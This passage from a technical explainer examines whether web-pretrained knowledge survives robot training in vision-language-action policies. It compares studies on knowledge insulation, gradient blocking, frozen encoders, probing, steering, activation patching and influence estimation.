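Removing web pretraining can leave a policy too weak to test. The 5-billion-parameter models in the RT-2 and *Open X-Embodiment* papers are a rough example. Web pretraining raised the score by 33 points when the models were trained on RT-2's original demonstrations, and by 46 when they were trained on demonstrations from several kinds of robot and given a short image history. But both policies without pretraining barely worked, so we can't tell from the scores whether broad demonstrations would have helped a competent policy without web knowledge.

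The experiment with made-up names avoids this problem because it removes only one piece of knowledge. This time, the developer teaches only one of the two copies of the VLM that a garlic press is a "dax". Each copy then trains on 10,000 demonstrations with 20 objects or on 10,000 with 500 objects, which gives four policies. As before, the demonstrations include neither the object nor the name. With five unfamiliar objects on the table, the results might look like this (the scores are again invented):

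| | 20 objects | 500 objects |
|---|---|---|
| VLM taught "dax" | 25 | 70 |
| VLM not taught "dax" | 20 | 20 |

The policies in the second row have to guess, since nothing in their training data showed what a dax is. The policies in the first row can't have learned the name from the demonstrations, so the improvement from 25 to 70 would show that varied demonstrations taught the policy to act on a name it had learned from captions. If both scores in the first row were 70, the narrow demonstrations would have been enough. If both were near 20, the policy would not have been using the name, even with varied demonstrations.

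A developer with an existing policy can run an easier test by asking the original VLM to point to each unseen test object in a picture. If broad demonstrations help the policy use the VLM's knowledge, adding homes to the demonstrations should help most with the objects the VLM can find. If they help because the test objects resemble demonstrated ones, the gain should depend on how similar the objects are.

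The crossed design needs more trials to detect a smaller interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction, a developer needs about 200 trials for each of the four policies, or 800 in total. For the 45-point interaction in the "dax" example, about 40 trials per policy would be enough.

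## Checking whether web knowledge survives robot training

A policy can fail to find a funnel because its VLM never learned what a funnel is, because robot training erased that knowledge, or because the knowledge is still in the backbone but doesn't affect the robot's movements. A better VLM helps only if the original one lacked the concept. If robot training erased the knowledge, the developer should change that training. If the knowledge is intact but doesn't affect movement, more web data may not help.

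### One scene, three questions

The success rate can't separate these causes, but a developer can ask about the same scene in three ways:

1. Show the original VLM an image from the robot's camera and ask where the funnel is.
2. Take the backbone out of the trained policy, show it the same image and ask the same question.
3. Leave the objects where they are, tell the robot to pick up the funnel, and record which object it goes for.

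The image should come from the robot's camera because a VLM that recognises a funnel in a product photograph may miss one that is small or half hidden.

| Original VLM | Trained backbone | Robot | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The VLM never had the concept |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Robot training erased the concept, or damaged the backbone's ability to answer |
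| Right | Right | Wrong | The concept is still there but doesn't reach the action |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The concept survives, but the backbone can't put it into words |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The demonstrations taught the concept, or the VLM couldn't handle the question |

Suppose the developer tests 100 scenes. The original VLM answers correctly in 90, the trained backbone answers correctly in 60 of those 90, and the robot goes for the right object in 35 of those 60. In 25 scenes, the backbone answered correctly but the robot went elsewhere. In another 30, robot training damaged either the concept or the ability to answer. Three separate averages wouldn't give this breakdown, because the robot might have succeeded in scenes where the backbone failed.

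### Robots that answer by moving a cube

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) turns questions from existing VLM benchmarks into short simulated robot tasks. Two pictures lie on a table, and the robot answers by placing a cube on one of them. The 1,720 questions cover 12 categories, including colours, clock times, traffic signs and celebrities. Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a robot that always chooses the left picture scores 50%.

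They also showed VLMs the first image of each episode and asked whether a named picture was there and, if so, whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. Two of the policies can be compared with the VLMs they were built from, OpenVLA with Prismatic and π0 with PaliGemma:

| Category | Prismatic, in text | OpenVLA, by action | PaliGemma, in text | π0, by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
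| Colour | 96% | 89% | 47% | 86% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 48% | 49% |
| Clock time | 96% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 99% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Living world | 82% | 52% | 49% | 45% |
| Traffic | 76% | 46% | 49% | 48% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 49% | 50% |

OpenVLA scores 89% on colour, which shows that it can put the cube where it needs to go, so poor motor control doesn't explain its 50% on celebrities. Prismatic, the original VLM, located 99% of them, so the failure arose during or after robot training. On counting, Prismatic itself was close to chance, so forgetting can't be the main reason OpenVLA fails. Across all 12 categories, Prismatic averages 78% and OpenVLA 53%.

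The comparison between PaliGemma and π0 is much less informative. PaliGemma scored between 47% and 53% in every category, even colour. A VLM that always named the same side would score 50%, so PaliGemma probably had trouble with the question format. We therefore can't tell what web knowledge π0 lost. Its 86% on colour may come from PaliGemma's web pretraining or from demonstrations with coloured objects.

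Kachaev and colleagues didn't ask the trained backbones the questions in text, so the celebrity scores don't make clear whether training erased the concept or only stopped it from influencing the robot's actions. In four other categories, they could partly predict the right answer from the policies' internal features, so at least some of the information probably survived.

They also found that policies trained on vision-language data alongside robot data did better on average. Over the 12 categories, three such policies averaged 72% (Magma), 62% (Xiaomi-Robotics-R0) and 56% (InternVLA-M1), while three trained mostly on robot data averaged 56% (SpatialVLA), 53% (OpenVLA) and 50% (π0). Magma accounts for much of the difference, and the policies also use different VLMs, so this is weak evidence that co-training helps. But Magma chose the right celebrity in 94% of episodes, which shows that a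 policy can act on this kind of knowledge.

Further fine-tuning on a small pick-and-place dataset lowered OpenVLA's score on colour from 89% to 82%, and on clock times from 49% to 37%. OpenVLA was already guessing on clock times before this fine-tuning, so the second drop doesn't show forgetting. A cube that lands on neither picture counts as a failure, so scores well below 50% may mean that the robot was missing both.

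### Lost answers and lost concepts

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tested trained backbones on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. PaliGemma scored 53.8%. After robot training, the backbone of π0.5 scored 8.2%, and the backbone of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates movements as discrete tokens, scored 9.9%.

The text that π0.5 produced suggests that severe forgetting doesn't fully explain these scores. When asked to describe robot scenes, it wrote fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" instead of sentences. A backbone that writes "kitchen pan" when the picture contains a pan still connects the object with its name, but it has lost much of its ability to write a caption. A benchmark that compares its output with a full answer therefore gives it almost no credit.

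A VLM can answer poorly about a concept that its features still represent, because it recognises objects and produces words in different steps. Its layers first build internal features, and a final step converts these into probabilities for the next token. If robot training includes no ordinary text, nothing keeps that final step working as the features change. The backbone may also learn to produce action tokens after every instruction. In either case, the features may still carry the concept to the action expert, as with the backbones from Toyota's experiments.

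The result for π0.5 is surprising because its makers co-trained it on web data to prevent this kind of loss. However, Aissi and colleagues tested a version that performs LIBERO tasks, which weren't part of π0.5's original training. That version had presumably been fine-tuned further on robot data, and could have lost its ability to answer questions then. The 8.2% therefore isn't a fair measure of what co-training preserves.

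They then restored much of the lost ability by merging each trained backbone with the original VLM:

1. Subtract the original weights from the trained ones, layer by layer, to get the change that robot training made.
2. Split each layer's change into many simpler components, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
3. Learn a number between 0 and 1 for each component, which sets how much of it to keep. The merged model has to match both PaliGemma's captions and the policy's movements.

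The merged π0.5 answered 48.7% of the VQAv2 questions correctly. Its success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks were 89%, 88% and 93%, compared with 88%, 90% and 96% before merging. The learned numbers were essential, since a half-and-half average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST answered 21.7% of the questions correctly and completed no LIBERO tasks.

So a single set of weights can both answer questions and control the robot. But the recovery doesn't prove that π0.5 had kept the knowledge, because merging puts part of the original VLM back. It also doesn't show that the robot can act on the restored knowledge. Many LIBERO tasks can be solved from the scene alone, and these experiments didn't test the robot on unseen concepts.

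A better way to find out whether a concept survived is to compare the probabilities the backbone assigns to a few possible answers, so that it doesn't have to write a sentence. If that simple test fails, the developer can retrain the backbone briefly on questions about familiar objects, with no picture or mention of a funnel. If it can then point to a funnel among other unfamiliar objects, it must be drawing on knowledge that survived robot training, because the retraining only taught it how to answer. Failure would be less conclusive, since the retraining may have been too short.

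### How knowledge insulation works

Physical Intelligence has tried several ways of limiting the damage. According to Stulp and colleagues, it first compressed movements into discrete tokens for π0-FAST, then split π0.5's training into a phase with discrete tokens and a phase with an action expert. In May 2025 the company published *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues), which describes a method called knowledge insulation that combines the two phases.

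The method addresses a problem with the way π0 learns. During training, each error produces a gradient, which specifies how every weight should change to reduce that error. Early in training, the errors of π0's action expert mostly reflect its own random starting weights, but their gradients still reach the backbone and alter what the VLM learned from the web. Knowledge insulation prevents this as follows:

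1. The backbone starts with PaliGemma's weights, and a much smaller action expert starts with random ones.
2. A tokenizer called FAST compresses each recorded chunk of movements into discrete tokens. The backbone learns to predict these tokens in the same way that it learned to predict words.
3. The backbone also trains on captions, questions about images, object locations and robot planning data.
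4. At the same time, the expert learns to produce continuous movements from the backbone's features. Its gradients stop before they reach the backbone.
5. The expert can't see the discrete action tokens, which would give away the answer.
6. When the robot runs, only the expert produces movements. This avoids the slow token-by-token generation of π0-FAST, which needs about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement.

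If $\theta_b$ stands for the backbone's weights, $\theta_a$ for the expert's and $h(\theta_b)$ for the features that the expert reads, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_b)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(\theta_a,\ \mathrm{sg}[h(\theta_b)]\big).$$

The first term covers both words and action tokens, and the second is the expert's flow-matching loss. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, passes the features on unchanged but treats them as constants in the gradient calculation, so the second term can change only the expert.

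An alternative is to freeze the backbone, which preserves all of its web knowledge. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the robot scored 0%. They conclude that a VLM's features aren't sufficient for control until the VLM has trained on robot data.

A policy with a frozen VLM can do better than that 0%. In the APT experiments, Xu and colleagues' policy did well on unseen objects with its VLM unchanged. But its action expert had already trained on a large amount of robot data, and its tasks were easier than folding a shirt or opening a kitchen drawer.

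### What insulation improved

Driess and colleagues give an example of the problem they wanted to solve. When they told a robot clearing a table to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. With insulation, the robot moved the spoon. This robot's training data presumably included many spoons, so the example is stronger evidence that π0 failed to follow an instruction than that it lost web knowledge.

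In a drawer task in unfamiliar surroundings, the insulated policy followed instructions better than π0 and a version that learned both kinds of action but let the expert's gradients through. The scores appear mainly in charts. π0 may have done worse partly because it learns slowly, since it needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on the table-clearing task.

The team also had a mobile robot move unseen objects from a kitchen counter into an open drawer. Training on web data was particularly important for going to the right object, so blocking the gradients wasn't enough by itself. But policies trained with web data could follow instructions well even when the expert's gradients reached the backbone. Web data and gradient blocking therefore seem to have partly overlapping effects. When the team left out web data on the table-clearing task, language following suffered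 most in the policy without gradient blocking.

Each policy ran only 10 episodes per task. With one choice of object per episode, the margin of error on a difference between two policies could be as large as 44 percentage points. Table clearing provides more evidence because each episode involves 12 objects. On a separate set of tabletop tasks from DROID, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45 (each ±0.09), so those differences may be due to chance.

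Driess and colleagues acknowledge that language following is still far from perfect. They think correlations in the training data keep the model from following some instructions. Gradient blocking can't remove these correlations, because the backbone learns its action tokens from the same demonstrations. The model could retain the concept of a spoon and still repeat the usual movement for the scene.

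### Wall-OSS-0.5 lets the gradients through

A year later, the company X Square Robot reached the opposite conclusion about gradient blocking in its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026). Wall-OSS-0.5 is an open policy that, like the insulated policy, trains its backbone on discrete action tokens and vision-language data and uses an action expert to move the robot. The main differences are these:

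| | Knowledge insulation | Wall-OSS-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | PaliGemma | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
| Action tokens | FAST, a fixed compression method | A learned tokenizer, trained to align movements with visual features |
| Expert's gradients | Blocked | Reach the backbone |
| Expert's training loss | Standard flow matching | Error measured on the recovered movement |

The team compared four ways of training its own model on five real-robot tasks. All four started from the same VLM, trained for 70,000 steps and included vision-language data:

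| Training | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Action tokens, all gradients allowed | 57.0% |
| Action tokens, gradients blocked at first and then allowed | 49.6% |
| No action tokens | 36.6% |
| Action tokens, expert's gradients blocked throughout | 31.9% |

The 25-point gap between the best and worst versions is probably real. If the team ran 10 trials per task, as in its other tests, and progress varied with a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error would be about 14 points. According to the report, blocking also did worse on every task. The gap between 57.0% and 49.6% could easily be due to chance.

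The blocked version seems to have failed because its expert hadn't learned the movements well, not because its backbone had lost knowledge. The expert's training error fell more slowly and stayed higher, while all four versions scored about the same on questions about images, with the blocked version marginally ahead. In this experiment, letting the gradients through barely affected the backbone's performance on those questions, perhaps because every version kept training on vision-language data. The question-answering scores were also a poor guide to how well the robot performed, since task progress ranged from 32% to 57%.

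The results still conflict on overall performance, because Driess and colleagues found that their insulated policy did best. The learned tokenizer, the VLM or the length of training might explain this. If PaliGemma learns most of what the expert needs from FAST tokens, blocking the expert's gradients does little harm. If Wall-OSS-0.5's tokens leave out details that precise movements require, its backbone may depend on the expert's gradients to learn them. It is odd that these gradients matter so much, though, because the X Square team estimates that they contribute only about 5% of the backbone's updates after early training. A fair comparison would train both designs with and without blocking, on the same data and until neither improved further.

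A test of whether web knowledge survives should also score the choice of object separately. The five-task comparison reports only task progress, so it can't show whether either method helps a robot use web knowledge about unfamiliar objects. A later comparison suggests that Wall-OSS-0.5's strength is movement. After Wall-OSS-0.5 and π0.5 were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, Wall-OSS-0.5 scored 61% on ten manipulation tasks and π0.5 scored 35%, but both scored 59% on five reasoning tasks.

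The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* also compares the finished model's answers with those of the original VLM:

| Test | Change from the original VLM |
|---|---|
| RealWorld VQA (general questions) | −15.0 points |
| ERQA (general questions) | −5.5 points |
| EO-Bench (understanding robot scenes) | +3.9 points |
| Where2Place (choosing where to put things) | +11.0 points |
| Embodied Grounding (locating objects for the robot) | +21.8 points |

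Scores fell on both general tests, although the changes average about +3 points and the report concludes that action training doesn't erode the model's grounded understanding of images and language. The largest gain, on the Embodied Grounding test, doesn't show that web knowledge survived, because the backbone probably learned much of what the test measures from robot data. X Square built the test from robot episodes and trained the model on 12 million examples generated from such episodes, including practice at locating objects.

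### Keeping one vision encoder frozen

One compromise is to protect part of the network and let the rest adapt. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (September 2025) freezes one vision encoder and trains another. It also represents the robot's movements as ordinary digits, so that the policy can reuse what the VLM learned about text, and draws half of each training batch from vision-language data.

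The team tested these changes on four simulated tasks (picking up a can, opening a drawer, closing a drawer and moving one object near another), with 300 episodes per task:

| OpenVLA version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original | 35.0% |
| One encoder frozen | 55.6% |
| Digits for movements | 50.3% |
| Vision-language data | 51.1% |
| Digits and vision-language data | 78.2% |
| All three changes | 78.5% |

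The second row is the most useful for judging whether preservation helps, because OpenVLA already has two vision encoders and the team could freeze one without adding weights or data. Success still rose by about 20 points. As with VLAct's frozen layers, the benefit probably comes from less forgetting or less overfitting. However, freezing the whole vision encoder hurt performance in VLM4VLA.

Once the policy had digits and vision-language data, freezing an encoder did not change the average on these tasks. It did seem to help when the team reworded the instruction to pick up a can. Success fell from 78% to 63% without the frozen encoder, and only from 90% to 85% with it. But on the task of moving one object near another, rewording did not lower success with or without the frozen encoder.

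For π0, all three changes together raised average success on the simulated tasks from 62.6% to 69.2%. The team also tested both policies on a real arm, with 25 trials on each of 12 tasks. Average success rose from 11% to 25% for OpenVLA and from 9% to 30% for π0. The original policies often reached for the nearest object instead of the one named. When a carrot lay beside the knife it was supposed to pick up, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of trials and the modified version in 36%.

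The modified policies also did much better on five question-answering benchmarks, which the team takes as evidence that the policies kept more of the VLM's abilities. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the added training data include questions about images. The robot tests can't show whether web knowledge survived, because they use cans, drawers, carrots and knives, which the demonstrations probably cover. A better test would compare the original OpenVLA with the version that has one frozen encoder and no added vision-language data. Both would train on the same demonstrations, none of which include funnels, and then try to find a funnel. If the modified version succeeded more often, neither extra practice with questions nor new web examples could explain the difference.

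## Looking for the source inside the network and in the training examples

A developer can also study an existing policy, either by looking inside the network for a concept such as "funnel" or by estimating which training examples contributed most to a behaviour. Neither method requires retraining the policy without its web data.

### Reading a concept from the activations

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular image and instruction. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these activations whether a concept is present. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to study π0.5. A linear probe computes $w^\top z + b$ from a vector of activations $z$, and learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. To probe for funnels, a developer would record activations for images with and without a funnel, train the probe on some scenes and test it on others.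 High accuracy on the test scenes means that the layer's activations contain information that distinguishes images with a funnel from those without one.

The policy may still ignore information that a probe can read. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that linear probes could easily read the instruction from the activations of the five VLAs they tested, but four of them gave the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene made the goal clear. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that an empty instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO's Object tasks.

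*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) found that in three VLAs, the action expert gets its information from the backbone through a narrow band of middle and late layers. A concept that a probe finds only outside this band may never reach the expert. One of the three, MolmoBot, succeeded in 46.7% of trials with only 3 of its 36 connections between backbone and expert, compared with 46.9% with all 36.

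In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) read concepts from individual neurons without training a probe. Each neuron they studied has a fixed vector of weights that makes some tokens more likely. One neuron in PaliGemma, for example, favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They sampled 10 neurons from each of the 18 layers in PaliGemma and in π0, and looked for neurons where at least 4 of the top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Such neurons were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, the original VLM.

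This suggests that robot training leaves much of the VLM's conceptual structure in place. But the vectors don't depend on the input, so a neuron associated with "keyboard" may never activate while the robot is working.

### Changing the activations

Steering means changing a network's activations and watching how its behaviour changes. The layers that Häon and colleagues studied have the output

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

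where $w_i$ is neuron $i$'s fixed vector and $f_i(x)$ is how active the neuron is for input $x$. They picked 10 or 20 neurons with top tokens related to "fast" or "slow", and held their activity at a constant value while OpenVLA attempted ten long LIBERO tasks. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting there was hardly any effect.

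They also steered π0-FAST on a real arm. First they fine-tuned it on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin at different heights and 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal at different speeds, with no mention of height or speed in the instructions. Across 10 trials per setting, activating "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and activating "slow" neurons the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, and neither did randomly chosen ones. The random neurons are an important control, because any disturbance to a network might slow a robot down. (The speed test compared predicted movements, since the robot carried out only the unsteered policy's actions.)

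The new episodes can't have taught the policy to connect the word "slow" with slow movement, because their instructions never mentioned speed. But π0-FAST had already trained on a large amount of other robot data, and some of the instructions in that data may have included words like "slowly". The policy could therefore have learned the connection from that earlier data or from web text.

Choosing an object is closer to the question about funnels. Grant and colleagues describe work in which Swann and others gave π0.5 an empty instruction on a real robot and changed which object it picked by steering features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents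 more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several. The autoencoder is meant to give each quantity its own direction.

The resulting directions still need careful interpretation. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and looked for features that were more active in tasks involving a given concept. They point out that an object and its location vary together in the training scenes, so a feature labelled "soup" might instead represent where the soup usually stands. An autoencoder can also lose information the policy needs. When they averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action tokens, the autoencoder still captured over 95% of the variation, but putting its output back into the policy reduced success from 90% to 3%.

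Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with a correct instruction and then with a corrupted one. During the corrupted run, they restored the activations from the correct run at one layer $\ell$ and measured

$$\mathcal{M}(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{correct}})-\mathcal{M}(a_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}),$$

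where $\mathcal{M}$ is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If restoring a layer greatly reduces the error, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

Using 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations, Wulff and Cangelosi found that both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "left" instead of "right", but much less to an instruction that named an object that wasn't in the scene. This agrees with the instruction-swap tests, in which policies often repeated the usual movement for a scene. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their method shows whether and where language affects an action, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

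Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5's backbone throughout whole episodes with the correct instruction, then patched them into runs with an empty instruction. This raised success on LIBERO's Goal tasks from 6% to 80%, close to the normal 90%, so the backbone's activations must carry most of what the policy needs from the instruction.

Their best-known result is less informative. When they replaced the action expert's activations in layers 16 and 17 with those from another task, π0.5 followed the other task's path 99.6% of the time. If the numbering starts at 0, these are the last two of 18 layers, so the replacement supplies a nearly finished movement, and we would expect the robot to follow it.

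### The same probe on three models

Finding a concept in a VLA, or even steering the model with it, doesn't show where the concept came from. To get evidence of its origin, researchers need to run the same probe on three models: the original VLM, the trained VLA, and a policy with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

| Original VLM | Trained VLA | From-scratch policy | Most likely explanation |
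|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Web pretraining supplied the concept, and robot training preserved it |
| High | High | High | Either source is enough, so the probe can't tell which one the VLA relied on |
| High | Low | Low | Robot training removed the concept or changed how the network represents it |
| Low | High | High | The demonstrations taught the concept |
| Low | High | Low | Co-training taught the concept, or web-trained features helped the VLA learn it from the demonstrations |

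The probe must not supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. A probe trained on labelled pictures of funnels may learn to recognise them from general visual features, even if the network has never connected the shape with the word. It is better to train the probe to judge whether part of an image shows the object named in the instruction, using only familiar objects such as cups and scissors, and then test it on funnels. The probe can succeed only if the network links the word "funnel" with the shape.

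Another useful check is a probe on the network's inputs, which shows how much the probe can work out without the later layers. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar baseline in its test of whether OpenVLA's activations predict how a scene will change.

A from-scratch policy might also score low because its vision is poor in general, so the developer should again subtract the loss on familiar objects. Suppose the probe is right about funnels 90% of the time in the VLA and 55% in the from-scratch policy, and right about cups 95% and 85% of the time. The difference specific to funnels is

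$$(90-55)-(95-85)=25$$

percentage points.

Besides the neuron counts in PaliGemma and π0, at least two other studies have made part of this comparison. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet-100 photographs from a model's features. Ordinary fine-tuning on actions made OpenVLA's features substantially worse for this task. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed π0 through fine-tuning and found that training on actions alone gradually eroded the structure inherited from pretraining. Policies that kept more of this structure tended to do better in unfamiliar situations, although this is only a correlation.

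*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) compares the original VLM, a VLA after robot pretraining, and the same VLA after fine-tuning, using maps of which parts of an image each model attends to when the instruction describes an emoji. None of these studies includes a policy trained from scratch, so they can show that web knowledge was available or that it faded, but they can't rule out that the demonstrations would have taught the same concept. Someone may have run the full comparison elsewhere.

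VLM4VLA trained three backbones on the same demonstrations, both from pretrained weights and from scratch. Probing these policies would take little extra work because it would require no further robot training. The test pictures could include objects missing from the simulators.

A similar comparison is possible for movement. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin and colleagues froze the original VLM and trained only an action network on its features. A small network couldn't extract effective actions, but a larger one partly could. One would expect this result if web training provides useful visual information but little motor skill.

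### Estimating the influence of a demonstration

Another approach starts from the behaviour and looks for the training examples behind it. A simple version uses the backbone's features to find the demonstrations most similar to the current scene. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) tested how well a robot performs when it acts by retrieving similar demonstrations. With features from the fine-tuned backbone, retrieval did better than the complete policy for two of the nine models on LIBERO and four on LIBERO-Plus. But similarity doesn't show that the policy learned its behaviour from the retrieved episodes, and the features used for matching may themselves come largely from web data.

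Influence estimation asks how the behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the training error on example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ for the score on the behaviour of interest. The influence of $z$ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

The last factor describes how the example pushes the weights. $H$ is the curvature of the total training error, so $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resist that push. The first factor converts the change in weights into a change in the score.

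Suppose the model has a single weight, and increasing it slightly changes the example's error at a rate of −2 and the score at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing this one would lower the score by about 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) extended this method to whole demonstrations. They ran a policy and estimated how each recorded moment had influenced each action the robot took. They then added up these influences for each demonstration, counting them as positive when the robot succeeded and negative when it failed.

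In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, and the policy often pulled horizontally on white even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls on white. After the team removed the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrained the policy, success rose to 84%. Each policy had 25 trials, so the 40-point gain has a margin of error of 24 points.

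That policy was small, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the APT team) adapted the method in *ATHENA* to π0, which has billions of weights. For six tasks on a real robot, they used influence scores to remove a third of the demonstrations, then retrained the policy. It succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 60% for a policy trained on all the data and 50% for one trained after a random third was removed. With 150 trials per policy, the margin of error on each difference is about 11 points. The gain over using all the data could be chance, but the gain over random removal probably isn't, so the scores contain information about which demonstrations matter.

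Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, used datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the examples in its training set. The most direct way to build one is to train many policies on random subsets of the data, measure how well each performs, and fit a score $\tau(z)$ to every example so that

$$\text{predicted performance}=\sum_{z\in D'}\tau(z)$$

for a subset $D'$. Training so many large policies is too expensive, so they also used metagradients, which follow the training process step by step to calculate how giving an example more weight would have changed the result. Instead of running the robot, they measured how well each policy predicted some held-out demonstrations. They also scored groups of examples, because the effect of a single one is usually small and noisy.

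All three teams used the scores mainly to choose better training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that such methods are distinctively valuable for explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. To explain how a robot finds a funnel, a developer would change CUPID's calculation to use whether the robot went for the funnel instead of whether it completed the task.

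### Why web examples are missing from the rankings

These teams wanted to know which demonstrations to keep, so they had little reason to score captions. Among related methods, *TUCO* (2026) scores simulated demonstrations for policies that train on both simulated and real ones, and *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces the predictions of VLMs to image-text examples. Ranking captions and demonstrations together is harder than either of these tasks.

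The method is most feasible for co-training, because when the same weights learn from captions and actions under one total error, as in RT-2, the formula applies to both. The two kinds of example still have different training objectives, and ranking them fairly requires a common unit, because an episode contains hundreds of moments while a caption is a single example. Knowledge insulation stops the expert's error from changing the backbone, so the weights don't minimise one combined error and the formula needs adjusting.

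Web pretraining poses a more basic problem for the standard formula, which assumes that training ends at a minimum determined by the training data. If this were true of fine-tuning on demonstrations, the starting weights would not matter and web pretraining would have no influence. The comparisons with random weights show that it has a large influence, so the formula leaves out the main way web data affect a policy. Metagradients could capture this effect in principle, but the calculation would have to go back through the VLM's entire pretraining.

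Few robot developers could attempt this, because many VLMs come with public weights but closed training data. Scoring so many examples also takes a lot of compute, though less than it used to. Xu and colleagues scored 560,500 moments for π0 in 25.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 8,055 without their shortcuts. At the same rate, a billion web pairs would take about 46,000 GPU-hours, or 14 million without the shortcuts. Xu and colleagues leave even robot pretraining to future work and warn that estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to it.

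### Cost and strength compared with retraining

A probe takes the fewest resources of these methods, since it needs only labelled images, activations and a simple classifier. Steering and patching also need robot trials or simulations. Influence estimation can take much more compute. Agia and colleagues report that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much compute as training the policy. A retraining ablation needs at least one more training run for each version of the data, and preferably several.

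Retraining directly measures the effect of removing data, while influence estimation predicts it from the effect of a very small change. The prediction is least reliable when many examples provide the same information. Suppose the web data contain 10,000 captioned images of funnels. Removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would have an influence close to zero, but removing all 10,000 might leave the robot unable to find a funnel. Low scores for individual captions would therefore be poor evidence that web data didn't matter. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method ignores such interactions between demonstrations.

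Influence scores are more useful for deciding what to remove before retraining. Physical Intelligence searched the robot data by hand to look for the source of π0.7's ability to use an air fryer. The team could also rank all the robot episodes by their influence on the steps the robot got right, then retrain one version without the 1,000 highest-ranked episodes and another without 1,000 random ones. If only the first version lost the ability, the robot data must have supplied something essential, perhaps in episodes whose labels never mention an air fryer. If neither version got worse, web pretraining would be a more plausible source, but the remaining robot episodes might still have been enough.
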